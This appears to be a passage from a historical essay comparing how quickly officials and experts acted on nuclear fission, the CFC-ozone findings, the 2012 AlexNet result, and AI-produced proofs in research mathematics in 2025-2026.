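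Natural uranium made a chain reaction harder to achieve. Only one uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235, the kind that slow neutrons split, and the common uranium-238 absorbs many neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones do, so the uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. In the spring of 1939, Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson tried water and thought they had shown it would work, until Placzek explained why it would not. In July Szilard calculated that graphite looked much better. But even he told the government in October, in a memorandum titled *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, that nobody could forecast the success of a large experiment "with any degree of assurance".

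By 1940 Joliot-Curie's group had found that the reaction died out in uranium and ordinary water, a result that could reassure or encourage, depending on the reader. That year *Scientific American* published an article by Jean Harrington called *Don't Worry—It Can't Happen*. Early the same year, Szilard studied a paper by the group on uranium and water, noticed how close the reaction had come to sustaining itself, and concluded that replacing the water with graphite would probably be enough. He asked Fermi what he thought of the paper, and Fermi said, "Not much."

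### Six thousand dollars

Columbia's physicists first approached the government in March 1939, within weeks of finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi went to Washington and explained the possibilities to a Navy committee in what Szilard called "his cautious way". The Navy asked to be kept informed. One of its advisers telephoned a physicist he knew to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist. In July Szilard asked the Navy for money and learned that it had almost no way to support such research.

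By then Szilard and his fellow Hungarian Eugene Wigner were worried that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. They drove to Long Island to ask Albert Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen, to write a warning. Einstein had not heard that a chain reaction might be possible, but he understood at once. The warning became a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, which Szilard drafted and Einstein signed. Alexander Sachs, an economist with connections at the White House, had promised to deliver it in person but did not do so until October, after war had begun in Europe. More than two months of the delay was therefore not caused by officials.

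Roosevelt quickly appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. It met on 21 October. Szilard had not planned to request money, but when the Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, asked how much he needed, he said about $2,000 for graphite, and perhaps $6,000 in all. Adamson replied that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars, not weapons. Wigner said politely that in that case perhaps somebody should cut the Army's budget. Adamson told them they could have the $2,000.

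The committee's report of 1 November mentioned both atomic power and an atomic bomb, and recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. The first money, $6,000, arrived in February 1940. Szilard later found it incredible that nobody in the United States did any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. Officials shared responsibility for this with others. While waiting for the graphite, Fermi turned to cosmic rays. The research director of the Union Carbon and Carbide Company told Szilard that he was a gambling man but could not gamble with the stockholders' money, and the company declined to lend Szilard any graphite.

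The measurements on the graphite were encouraging but inconclusive. Henry Smyth, a physicist who wrote the official account of the project, quotes a summary from the spring of 1940 that described the chain reaction as "not definitely proven" and "still further from being definitely disproven". In June Briggs told a group of scientific advisers, including Szilard and Fermi, that he was disbanding them. He explained that if the government spent half a million dollars and the reaction failed, Congress might investigate, and it would look bad that foreigners had recommended the spending. Szilard says this stopped the work for six months. That is an exaggeration, because the Physics History Network's *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942* records that the Navy agreed in July to put $100,000 into separating the two kinds of uranium.

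By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen projects costing about $300,000 in total. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, compares this with the several million dollars it had approved for a single radar laboratory. A committee choosing between the two in 1940 had good reason to favour radar, which could help in the war already going on. The Physics History Network also cautions that Richard Rhodes, in the best-known history of the bomb, sometimes judges the pace of support too harshly because he knows what came later. But the poor prospects of a bomb can't justify the delay in measuring how many neutrons graphite absorbs, since the measurement cost only a few thousand dollars and mattered whether the answer was yes or no.

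### The British report

A chain reaction in a large pile of natural uranium might drive a ship, but the pile would be too big and the reaction too slow for a bomb. Fermi said in 1939 that there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". A bomb became plausible early in 1940, when Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a fairly small lump of pure uranium-235 would explode. Fast neutrons would carry the reaction, so it would need no moderator.

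Mark Oliphant, the head of their department, thought it almost hopeless to try to convince the authorities before anyone had seen the heat of a chain reaction, according to a letter quoted by the Nuclear Museum. He was too pessimistic. The British government set up a group of physicists, code-named MAUD, to investigate. The MAUD Committee (1941) reported that it had started "with more skepticism than belief" but had changed its mind. It estimated that a bomb with about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, that a plant to separate the material would cost about £5 million, and that the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because less than the critical amount of uranium-235 does nothing.

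Meanwhile, American reviewers had reported twice to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran Roosevelt's wartime research. In May 1941 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Arthur Compton promised a bomb at some indefinite date, no earlier than 1945, and discussed it only in terms of slow neutrons. The second report, in July, contained no promise of immediate applications. Bush wanted to know whether uranium would matter in the current war, and he could not tell from either report.

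Oliphant flew to the United States in August 1941 to find out why the British findings had made little progress in Washington. He discovered that Briggs had put the papers in his safe without showing them to his committee. The Nuclear Museum's *Mark Oliphant* dates the report's arrival to about March, but Smyth dates the official report to 15 July, so any papers Briggs received in the spring were probably earlier ones. Oliphant then lobbied Fermi, Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley and James Conant, Bush's deputy. Bush and Conant had already seen a draft of the British report that summer through their London office.

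On 9 October 1941 Bush described the British conclusions to Roosevelt, who told him to find out as fast as possible whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost, but not to begin production. A third panel report, from the National Academy of Sciences (1941), followed on 6 November and warned that explosive fission might become "the predominant factor in military action" within a few years. It estimated that between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235 would be needed. Bush announced a larger, reorganised programme just before the Japanese attacked Pearl Harbor, so America's entry into the war can't explain the decision, though it surely sped up what followed. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt gave his written approval on 19 January 1942 in a note that began "V. B. OK".

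The British report gave American officials estimates of weight, cost and delivery date from people they respected. Until then they had heard that something remarkable might be possible, mostly from recent immigrants whom the Army and Navy did not fully trust. The Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium* says that the government kept foreign-born scientists off the reorganised committee in deference to the military's views. Those scientists knew the subject best. Fear of Germany also moved officials, but it was evidently not enough by itself, since Szilard had warned them about Germany in 1939.

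Nobody had yet produced a chain reaction. Fermi's largest pile so far, in September 1941, had given disappointing results. He succeeded on 2 December 1942, under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago, with a stack of graphite blocks and about 46 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the website of a book on the dangers of AI, describes how Fermi ordered a control rod out by another twelve inches and predicted that the radioactivity would now climb without levelling off. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, although *k*, the ratio of neutrons in one generation to the generation before, was only about 1.0006. The bomb programme had by then been under way for a year.

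### How chlorine destroys ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers began using them in refrigerators around 1930 because they are neither flammable nor poisonous, and later put them in spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids. CFCs react with almost nothing, so they last for decades in the air. In *Nature* on 28 June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wrote that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine.

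Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A free chlorine atom attacks it in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, the chlorine takes an oxygen atom from the ozone and leaves ordinary oxygen. In the second, a loose oxygen atom combines with the one the chlorine took, which frees the chlorine to react with another ozone molecule. Chlorine is a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound, so a small quantity of CFCs can do a lot of damage. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

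Molina and Rowland had predicted that the ozone layer would shrink, but nobody had yet seen it happen. CFC manufacturers, led by Du Pont, objected that the case rested on laboratory reactions and computer models. They also argued that volcanoes and sea spray put far more chlorine into the air than CFCs did, and that regulators should wait for measurements before damaging an industry. In 1975 Du Pont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were hazardous.

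The objection about volcanoes was poor, because rain washes most natural chlorine out of the lower air, while CFCs don't dissolve. The objection about measurements was stronger. Ozone varies so much from season to season and year to year that nobody in the 1970s could have detected a loss of one or two per cent. The models' predictions also kept changing. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone. Its estimate rose to about 16% in 1979 and fell to between 2% and 4% by 1984, as chemists remeasured the reaction rates. But every estimate predicted some loss, and in 1976 instruments on balloons detected chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the two reactions, in the stratosphere.

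Governments acted on spray cans first. Oregon passed a ban in 1975, and in 1978 the United States prohibited CFCs in most sprays. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans, while the European Community only capped production capacity and cut CFC use in aerosols by 30%. Spray cans were the easiest use to give up because manufacturers had cheap substitutes for CFCs and many American shoppers had already stopped buying aerosols. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators, foam and solvents was harder, and governments did not restrict those uses. Demand for them kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world CFC production was back near its 1974 level.

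### The hole over Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast, since the 1950s. Scientists measure the total ozone overhead in Dobson units, and 300 units would form a layer three millimetres thick at sea-level pressure and freezing point. In *Nature* on 16 May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that the October average had fallen from about 300 units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984. Antarctica had lost a third of its springtime ozone, whereas models predicted a loss of a few per cent over many decades. The group had seen low values in several earlier springs and checked them with a second instrument before publishing.

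NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over the same region since late 1978. Its software flagged readings below 180 units as suspect, since such low values seemed impossible, but kept them. In 1984 NASA's scientists noticed a cluster of flagged readings over Antarctica. The ground station at the South Pole had reported about 300 units, so they reasonably wondered whether the satellite was at fault, but the South Pole figures turned out to be wrong. The team had already submitted a summary of its findings for a conference in August 1985 when Farman's paper appeared. The popular story that NASA's computers threw away the low readings as errors, and that the agency missed the hole until the British announced it, is therefore wrong.

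The flag probably delayed NASA by a year or two at most, because few readings had fallen below 180 units before 1982 or 1983. NASA had kept the data, so it could soon show that the ozone loss covered all of Antarctica. When Richard Stolarski and colleagues published the satellite maps in *Nature* in August 1986, hardly any specialist still doubted that the hole was real.

### A treaty before the explanation

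Scientists disagreed about what caused the hole. Under Molina and Rowland's theory, most of the ozone loss should have occurred about 40 kilometres up, where loose oxygen atoms are common. The hole was mostly between 12 and 20 kilometres, where there are too few of them for the second reaction to work fast enough. Some scientists thought the winds had changed and were lifting ozone-poor air from below. Others blamed nitrogen compounds produced by a peak in the Sun's activity. In 1986, Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that ice clouds, which form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, convert stable chlorine compounds into ones from which sunlight releases chlorine in spring. Laboratory work showed that pairs of ClO molecules could then keep the destruction going without loose oxygen atoms.

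The explanations led to different predictions, which scientists could test by flying into the hole. If chlorine was responsible, the air inside should contain a great deal of ClO, and ozone should be lowest where ClO was highest. NASA flew a converted spy plane from southern Chile in August and September 1987 and found both. One of the flights that showed this most clearly took place on 16 September, the day 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer. The scientists announced their first results two weeks after the signing.

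Diplomats could sign the treaty without knowing whether chlorine or wind had caused the hole. They had been discussing CFCs for years, and had adopted a framework agreement in Vienna in March 1985, two months before Farman's paper. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators worked from the global models and left Antarctica aside. But the hole probably influenced them, since newspapers and television were full of it.

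The terms were also moderate at first and easy to change. The parties agreed to freeze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, cut it by a fifth from 1993 and halve it by the end of the decade. They agreed to review the evidence regularly, so a country could sign without accepting the most alarming forecasts, and the parties could tighten the limits if those forecasts came true.

Industry had also become less hostile. American companies had already lost the spray-can market and feared that Congress would restrict them further while their European rivals carried on. In September 1986 Du Pont backed international limits. It had said it could produce substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. Even so, in early March 1988 its chairman told senators that the evidence didn't justify a drastic cut. On 15 March an international panel of more than a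 hundred scientists attributed the hole mainly to CFCs and reported that ozone was declining over the Northern Hemisphere too. Nine days later Du Pont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The parties to the treaty agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries.

### Two kinds of official action

By the measure used for the earlier cases, the officials were early both times. Roosevelt approved the search for a bomb 14 months before anyone had produced a chain reaction, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before the decisive evidence about the hole became public. But a warning is useful only if somebody acts before the danger arrives, so it is fairer to count from the date when the danger became a serious possibility. Roosevelt met Bush in October 1941, two years and seven months after the discovery that fission releases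 neutrons. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a little over 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper, though the United States banned CFC spray cans after only four.

The ozone negotiators needed rival countries and companies to give up something profitable, while Roosevelt could start a research programme with money and a few words to Bush, so the longer delay isn't evidence that the negotiators were slower to understand. The American response to fission also did nothing to prevent atomic bombs. Szilard had wanted to keep Germany from getting one first, and the government responded by building its own.

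| | Nuclear fission | CFCs and ozone |
|---|---|---|
| First claim | January 1939, when Hahn and Strassmann's paper appeared | June 1974 for the prediction, and May 1985 for the hole |
| Decisive evidence | January 1939 for fission, and 2 December 1942 for the chain reaction | August 1986 at the latest for the hole, and September 1987 for its cause |
| Specialists' acceptance | End of January 1939 for fission; for the bomb, July 1941 among the British reviewers and November 1941 among the American ones | 1986 for the hole, and March 1988 for its cause |
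| Wider acceptance | Early 1939 for fission, and August 1945 for the bomb, after Hiroshima | 1986 for the hole, and 1988 for its cause |
| Official action | October 1939 for the committee, and October 1941 for the first serious effort | 1978 for the American ban on most CFC sprays, and 16 September 1987 for the Montreal Protocol |

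## Deep learning and the 2012 image recognition contest

In October 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won a contest for programs that recognise objects in photographs. Their program, now known as AlexNet, got 15.3% of the test images wrong, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet was a neural network, a kind of program that most vision researchers had given up on and neglected for years. Its success began the boom in deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Vision researchers accepted the contest result almost as quickly as physicists had accepted fission, although people often tell the story as another case of experts who would not look at the evidence.

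### Learned features and hand-designed ones

To a computer, a photograph is a grid of numbers for brightness and colour, and a recognition program has to turn those numbers into a word such as "leopard". Before 2012 the best programs did this in stages, most of which people had designed. The 2012 entry from Oxford was typical, judging by the description that ImageNet, the project behind the contest, published with the results. It used rules that researchers had designed to measure colours and the directions of edges in many small patches of the image, then condensed the measurements into two lists of about 135,000 numbers each. Only the last stage, which matched these lists to words such as "leopard", learned from labelled photographs.

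A neural network learns all the stages from the labelled photographs. It consists of many simple units called neurons, and each neuron in AlexNet's inner layers did a small sum:

output = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

The *x*'s are the neuron's inputs, the *w*'s are weights that set how much each input counts, and *b* is a constant. Suppose a neuron takes the brightness of two neighbouring pixels as inputs, with weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of zero. If the inputs are 0.9 and 0.1, the output is 0.8. If the pixels are equally bright, the output is zero. The neuron therefore detects an edge, and neurons in later layers can combine edges into shapes.

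Training sets the weights, starting from random values. The computer runs a labelled photograph through the network and works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would have made the right answer more likely. It then adjusts all the weights slightly and moves on to the next photograph. Backpropagation is the method for calculating these adjustments, working backwards from the last layer. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Hinton and two colleagues popularised it in 1986, though others had found the basic idea earlier.

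AlexNet, the winning network, had eight layers and 60 million weights. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper on AlexNet, shows that the first layer had learned to detect edges at various angles and blobs of colour. These detectors were similar to the features that people had been designing by hand.

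### A test with hidden answers

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, began assembling the ImageNet collection in 2007. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". She and a graduate student calculated that choosing and labelling the pictures with student help would take more than 18 years, but they finished in about two by paying people online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The collection had 14 million photographs in nearly 22,000 categories. When Li presented it at the main computer vision conference in 2009, the organisers gave her a poster session instead of a talk.

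Li started the contest in 2010 to attract interest. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, including some 120 breeds of dog. For the 2012 contest, they then ran the programs on 100,000 new photographs, whose labels the organisers kept secret, and submitted the results. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) credits this arrangement with making methods directly comparable on an unprecedented scale.

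Each photograph had only one official label, even if it showed several things. A program that answered "apple" for a picture of a strawberry and an apple might lose the point unfairly, so the organisers allowed five guesses:

top-5 error = photographs with no correct label among the five guesses ÷ all test photographs

Five random guesses would give an error of 99.5%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng, Su and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' own history, reports that scoring only the first guess instead of all five put the entries in the same order.

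The first two contests were disappointing, and Li began to wonder whether she had lost her bet. Eleven teams entered the classification task in 2010, and the best had an error rate of 28.2%. Only four entered in 2011, and the best error rate was 25.8%.

### Florence, October 2012

Six teams entered in 2012. Five used hand-designed features, and their errors ranged from 26.2% to 34.5%, so the best of them did slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The Toronto team's 15.3% came from an entry trained on extra ImageNet pictures. Using only the supplied pictures, the team had an error of 16.4%, which is a fairer comparison with the runner-up's 26.2%. The difference was 9,750 of the 100,000 test photographs, and luck in the choice of photographs could have shifted either score by only about 0.3 percentage points. The 16.4% came from averaging the predictions of five networks, but a single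 network had an error of about 18%.

The winners also could not have faked the result, because the organisers held the labels and marked the entries. Krizhevsky and his colleagues only had to submit a file of answers, whereas the Wright brothers had asked people to believe their witnesses. The organisers had no particular liking for neural networks. Li recalls that she and most others thought of the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass".

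The organisers told entrants the results on 8 October, and the teams presented their work at a workshop in Florence on 12 October, according to ImageNet's timetable. Li, who had a baby at home in California, had planned to skip the workshop but flew in for it. After Krizhevsky's talk, Yann LeCun stood up and called the result "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". LeCun was not a neutral observer, since he had developed convolutional networks two decades earlier.

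Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher at Berkeley, is a better witness because he had been a sceptic. In his 2017 account, everyone in Florence was impressed and nobody disputed the score, but people argued about how general the result was. They sensibly asked whether a network that could name the main object in a photograph could also find every object in a crowded scene, and whether other groups could repeat the success. They also had a reasonable worry that the training method might settle on a poor set of weights, since no theory guaranteed a good one.

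Some time before the contest, Malik had told Hinton that vision researchers would need to see results on the realistic photographs they used themselves. The contest provided such results, and they changed his mind.

### Who switched, and when

The entries in the following years show how quickly the method spread. The figures below are for the classification task, using only the supplied training pictures:

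| Year | Teams | Teams using deep networks | Lowest top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 0 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 4 | 0 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 6 | 1 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 18 | 16 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 21 | 20 | 6.7% |

The one team without a deep network in 2014 had an error of 99.5%, the same as random guessing.

These counts exaggerate how many people changed their minds, because many of the entrants were new. Russakovsky and colleagues note that 24 teams took part across all the tasks in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and people who already liked neural networks now had a good reason to enter. The teams that lost in 2012 are better evidence of whether people changed their minds. Amsterdam used convolutional networks for classification the next year. Oxford tried both hand-designed features and a network, and ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* gives errors of 23.1%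 for the former and 17.7% for the latter. Oxford entered a combination of the two in 2013 and only networks in 2014. The University of Tokyo, the runner-up in 2012, kept to hand-designed features for another year, came 14th out of 18, and then added a network. The groups behind the other two losing entries did not return in 2013.

The 2013 results also showed that other researchers could come close to AlexNet's performance. A Berkeley team copied AlexNet almost exactly, leaving out one step, and its single network had an error of 19.2%, about a percentage point worse than the original. The team published its code, as Krizhevsky had done.

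The doubts about crowded scenes took longer to settle. In the 2013 contest for detection, which requires a program to find each object and draw a box round it, Amsterdam won with a system that still relied mainly on hand-designed features and used a network only to suggest which objects were likely. A purely network-based entry from LeCun's group scored lower. The doubt raised in Florence, that the result might not carry over to detection, was therefore still justified a year later, if only just. In November 2013 *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, by Girshick, Donahue, Darrell and Malik, described a system that used an older technique to pick out promising regions of an image and then ran a network like AlexNet on each one. It beat the existing methods on a standard detection test. By the 2014 contest, networks led in detection too.

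Krizhevsky and colleagues, who won the 2012 contest, call the vision community's response "impressive" and say that it switched to deep learning "over the next year or two", though they had more reason than anyone to complain about their reception. Companies moved faster, and within months Google paid $44 million for a firm that Hinton and his two students had set up to sell. Google's team won the 2014 contest with a network called GoogLeNet. Szegedy's *Building a deeper understanding of images* explains the name as a tribute to LeCun's early network, LeNet. In 2015 the winning error rate fell to 3.57%, below a trained person's rate of roughly 5%, and the organisers retired the classification task after 2017.

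The contest made acceptance easier because it had set the standard before anyone knew which method would win. The study *Academic competitions* (2023) calls the contest a catalyst and test bed for deep learning, though not the source of the ideas. Doubters could also repeat the work with little time and ordinary equipment. Training AlexNet took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games, whereas a doctor who doubted that antibiotics cured ulcers had to wait a year or more to see whether patients' ulcers came back.

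### The neglect before 2012

Neural networks had been reading handwriting for two decades by then. LeCun trained them to recognise digits at Bell Labs, and by the mid-1990s banks were using his system on cheques. At one point it read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to a history that Understanding AI quotes. Researchers noticed that success, but networks did badly on larger and more complicated images, and most of the field moved on to other methods. Malik remembers a joke that putting "neural networks" in a title lowered a paper's chances at a leading machine learning conference.

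Neural networks began to produce better results in 2009. Hinton's group trained one to recognise speech on Nvidia graphics cards, and the results surprised even him. He told a conference audience to buy the cards, then asked Nvidia for a free one, but the company refused. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland won handwriting contests in 2009 and a traffic sign recognition contest in 2011. By 2012, networks had an error rate below 0.3% on the standard test of handwritten digits, close to human performance.

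The leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators at about the time of the contest. Krizhevsky and colleagues, who won the contest, say the stated reason was that the paper used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They were summarising reviews of someone else's paper, but if their account is accurate, the reviewers were judging what research should look like rather than whether the program worked. Most vision researchers at the time believed that a network could never learn to recognise objects in ordinary photographs from labelled examples alone.

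The earlier successes did not prove them wrong. Digits and traffic signs are flat, standard shapes, and vision researchers considered the digit collections too simple to be a serious test. The labelled collections of ordinary photographs were too small to train a large network, which would have memorised the pictures instead of learning what they had in common. Nobody could have run the decisive test before ImageNet existed.

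Computing power was missing too. LeCun's document-reading network of 1998 had 60,000 weights, a thousandth as many as AlexNet. Graphics cards trained AlexNet hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could. If they were 200 times faster, the six days of training would have taken more than three years even on a 2012 processor. The winners agree that networks needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation", and they credit Li's team with the essential missing ingredient.

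One reader of Understanding AI's history replied that the conventional wisdom had been right, because the parts of AlexNet didn't work until somebody put them together. That is a little too generous to the experts. Nvidia had released the software for general computing on its cards in 2006, ImageNet came out in 2009, and nobody entered a deep network in the contests of 2010 or 2011. If more people had still been working on neural networks, one of them might have won a year or two sooner. As with continental drift, too few people thought the idea worth pursuing, but here the delay was probably short.

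### How far the method would reach

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, argued in the *New Yorker* on 25 November 2012 that a program that names objects in photographs might be no use for anything else. His article appeared six weeks after the contest results were presented in Florence. *Is "Deep Learning" a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* (pbokelly, 2012), a blog post from that week, describes it as partly a response to a recent article in the *New York Times*.

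Marcus accepted the results and called deep learning "important work, with immediate practical applications", but he had doubts about what the results implied. In a passage he reprinted in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), he wrote that deep learning networks had no way to represent causes, such as the link between a disease and its symptoms, and no obvious way to draw logical inferences. He expected them to have trouble with abstract ideas like "sibling", and thought the most powerful systems would use deep learning as one component among many.

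Marcus reasoned that people can apply a rule to things they have never met. Someone who learns that plonk implies queegle, and that queegle is false, can conclude that plonk is false without having seen an example of either. The kind of network Marcus had studied in the 1990s needed many examples to approximate such a rule. He therefore wanted to combine networks with symbol manipulation, the older approach to AI, in which a program applies explicit rules to symbols that stand for ideas.

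This was a fair reading of the evidence in 2012, when AlexNet could only attach one of 1,000 labels to a picture. Many others shared his doubts. MIT Technology Review (2017) warned that progress rested on a thirty-year-old breakthrough and would slow unless researchers confronted AI's serious limitations. In 2018 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said the field had to extend it to reasoning and causality.

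Some enthusiasts also claimed too much. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should "stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Changelog's *What would it take for artificial intelligence to make real progress?*, which excerpts a later article by Marcus, adds that no radiologist had been replaced by 2022. That radiologists kept their jobs is weak evidence about how well networks read scans, since radiologists do other work and hospitals change slowly, but Hinton himself had linked the two.

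Marcus's own forecasts have fared worse. In the mid-2010s he said in an interview, *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions in Artificial Intelligence?*, that "we're nowhere near" a system that could reliably summarise an article. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) listed ten concerns and concluded that general intelligence would also require other techniques. In 2022 he published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus, and ChatGPT came out that November. Language models, which are deep networks trained mainly to predict text, now summarise articles, explain which diseases cause which symptoms and write software. They can use ideas such as "sibling" without anyone having programmed them in. By 2026 they had helped to prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove.

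He can still point out that many of these systems mix techniques, as he recommended. They look things up, run conventional programs and, in mathematics, pass their proofs to a checker that manipulates symbols by fixed rules. But the network finds the proof, which is the kind of reasoning he thought networks would struggle with. Summaries still contain mistakes, so his doubts about whether networks can be trusted have held up better than his doubts about what they can do.

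In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus reviewed his 2022 article and marked most of it as still true, including the statement that machines were a long way from being able to "genuinely understand human language". Vision researchers had an agreed test and settled their argument in about a year, but the two sides of the language argument have never agreed on a test of genuine understanding, so it is hard to say what would prove Marcus wrong.

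For the contest result there was practically no acceptance delay. For the broader claim that deep networks were the best general method in computer vision, the decisive evidence and most specialists' acceptance arrived together, about 13 months after Florence. The five dates are these:

1. First claim: 12 October 2012, when the Toronto team presented its result in Florence. The claim that networks could learn to read images is older, and LeCun's group had published on handwritten digits by 1990.
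2. Decisive evidence: 13 October 2012 for the contest result, when the organisers released the full scores. For the broader claim it was November 2013, when other groups had repeated the result and extended it to detection.
3. Specialists' acceptance: October 2012 for the result, and November 2013 for the method in classification, when 16 of 18 teams used it. Detection followed in 2014.
4. Wider acceptance: from November 2012 in the press. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for 2018. Experts still disagree about how far the method can go without help from others.
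5. Official action: early 2013, when Google bought the winners' company.

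## AI proofs in research mathematics, 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025, AI was useful to research mathematicians mainly as an assistant. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that September that it could help a researcher who was stuck but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fourteen months later, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Other mathematicians accepted the proof within about a day, before any of them understood it. This is more surprising because the first big claim of the period, in October 2025, was false.

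### Ten Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left thousands of questions, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which are still open. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5, then OpenAI's latest model, had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, went further, announcing that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

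Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025). GPT-5 had found published solutions to the problems that Bloom hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post. As with the Norfolk telegram about the Wright brothers, someone had exaggerated another person's careful statement.

The mistake damaged OpenAI's credibility and gave mathematicians a good reason to ignore any announcement from the company that nobody outside it had checked. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, a Bloomberg column, went too far in treating it as a sign that the company's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". A careless post is evidence about the people who write the posts, but it is weak evidence of how good the next model will be.

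### The unit distance problem

The next big claim came with the checking already done. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs, if they form two equilateral triangles with a common side. For large numbers of points, the best arrangements anyone knew were based on square grids, and Erdős conjectured that nothing could do much better:

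number of unit distances ≤ *n*^(1 + *o*(1))

Here *o*(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + *ε*) unit distances for a fixed *ε* greater than zero. This contradicts the conjecture because a fixed *ε* eventually exceeds *o*(1).

*Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026) puts *ε* at about 10⁻³⁸, so the extra factor *n*^*ε* doesn't reach 2 until *n*, the number of points, has about 3 × 10³⁷ digits. Will Sawin, a human mathematician, soon raised the exponent, 1 + *ε*, to about 1.014, so the factor reaches 2 at about 3 × 10²¹ points.

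The paper had no human authors. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof for OpenAI. Nine outside mathematicians also checked it and wrote a companion paper explaining the argument. Summarised Essays' *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (2026) lists the nine, including Sawin, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, and Bloom, who had exposed the false claim in October. Bloom called the result "a $500 Erdős problem solved", referring to the prize Erdős had offered. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, said he would accept the paper for any journal "without hesitation".

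Specialists disagreed mildly about the result's importance. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Gowers calling it "a milestone in AI mathematics". Several experts in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* pointed out that proving Erdős right would have been richer than finding a counterexample, because a proof would probably have needed new ideas that mathematicians could use elsewhere. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the mathematical work at OpenAI, agreed that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". The model applied known tools from algebraic number theory to a problem where nobody had expected them to work.

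Some people outside the field rejected the result itself. In *On hope*, dated 2 June, Aaronson (2026) described persistent commenters on his blog who insisted that AI had not solved the problem and that he was a shill for the AI companies. The companion paper was already public by then, so they were denying something that had already happened.

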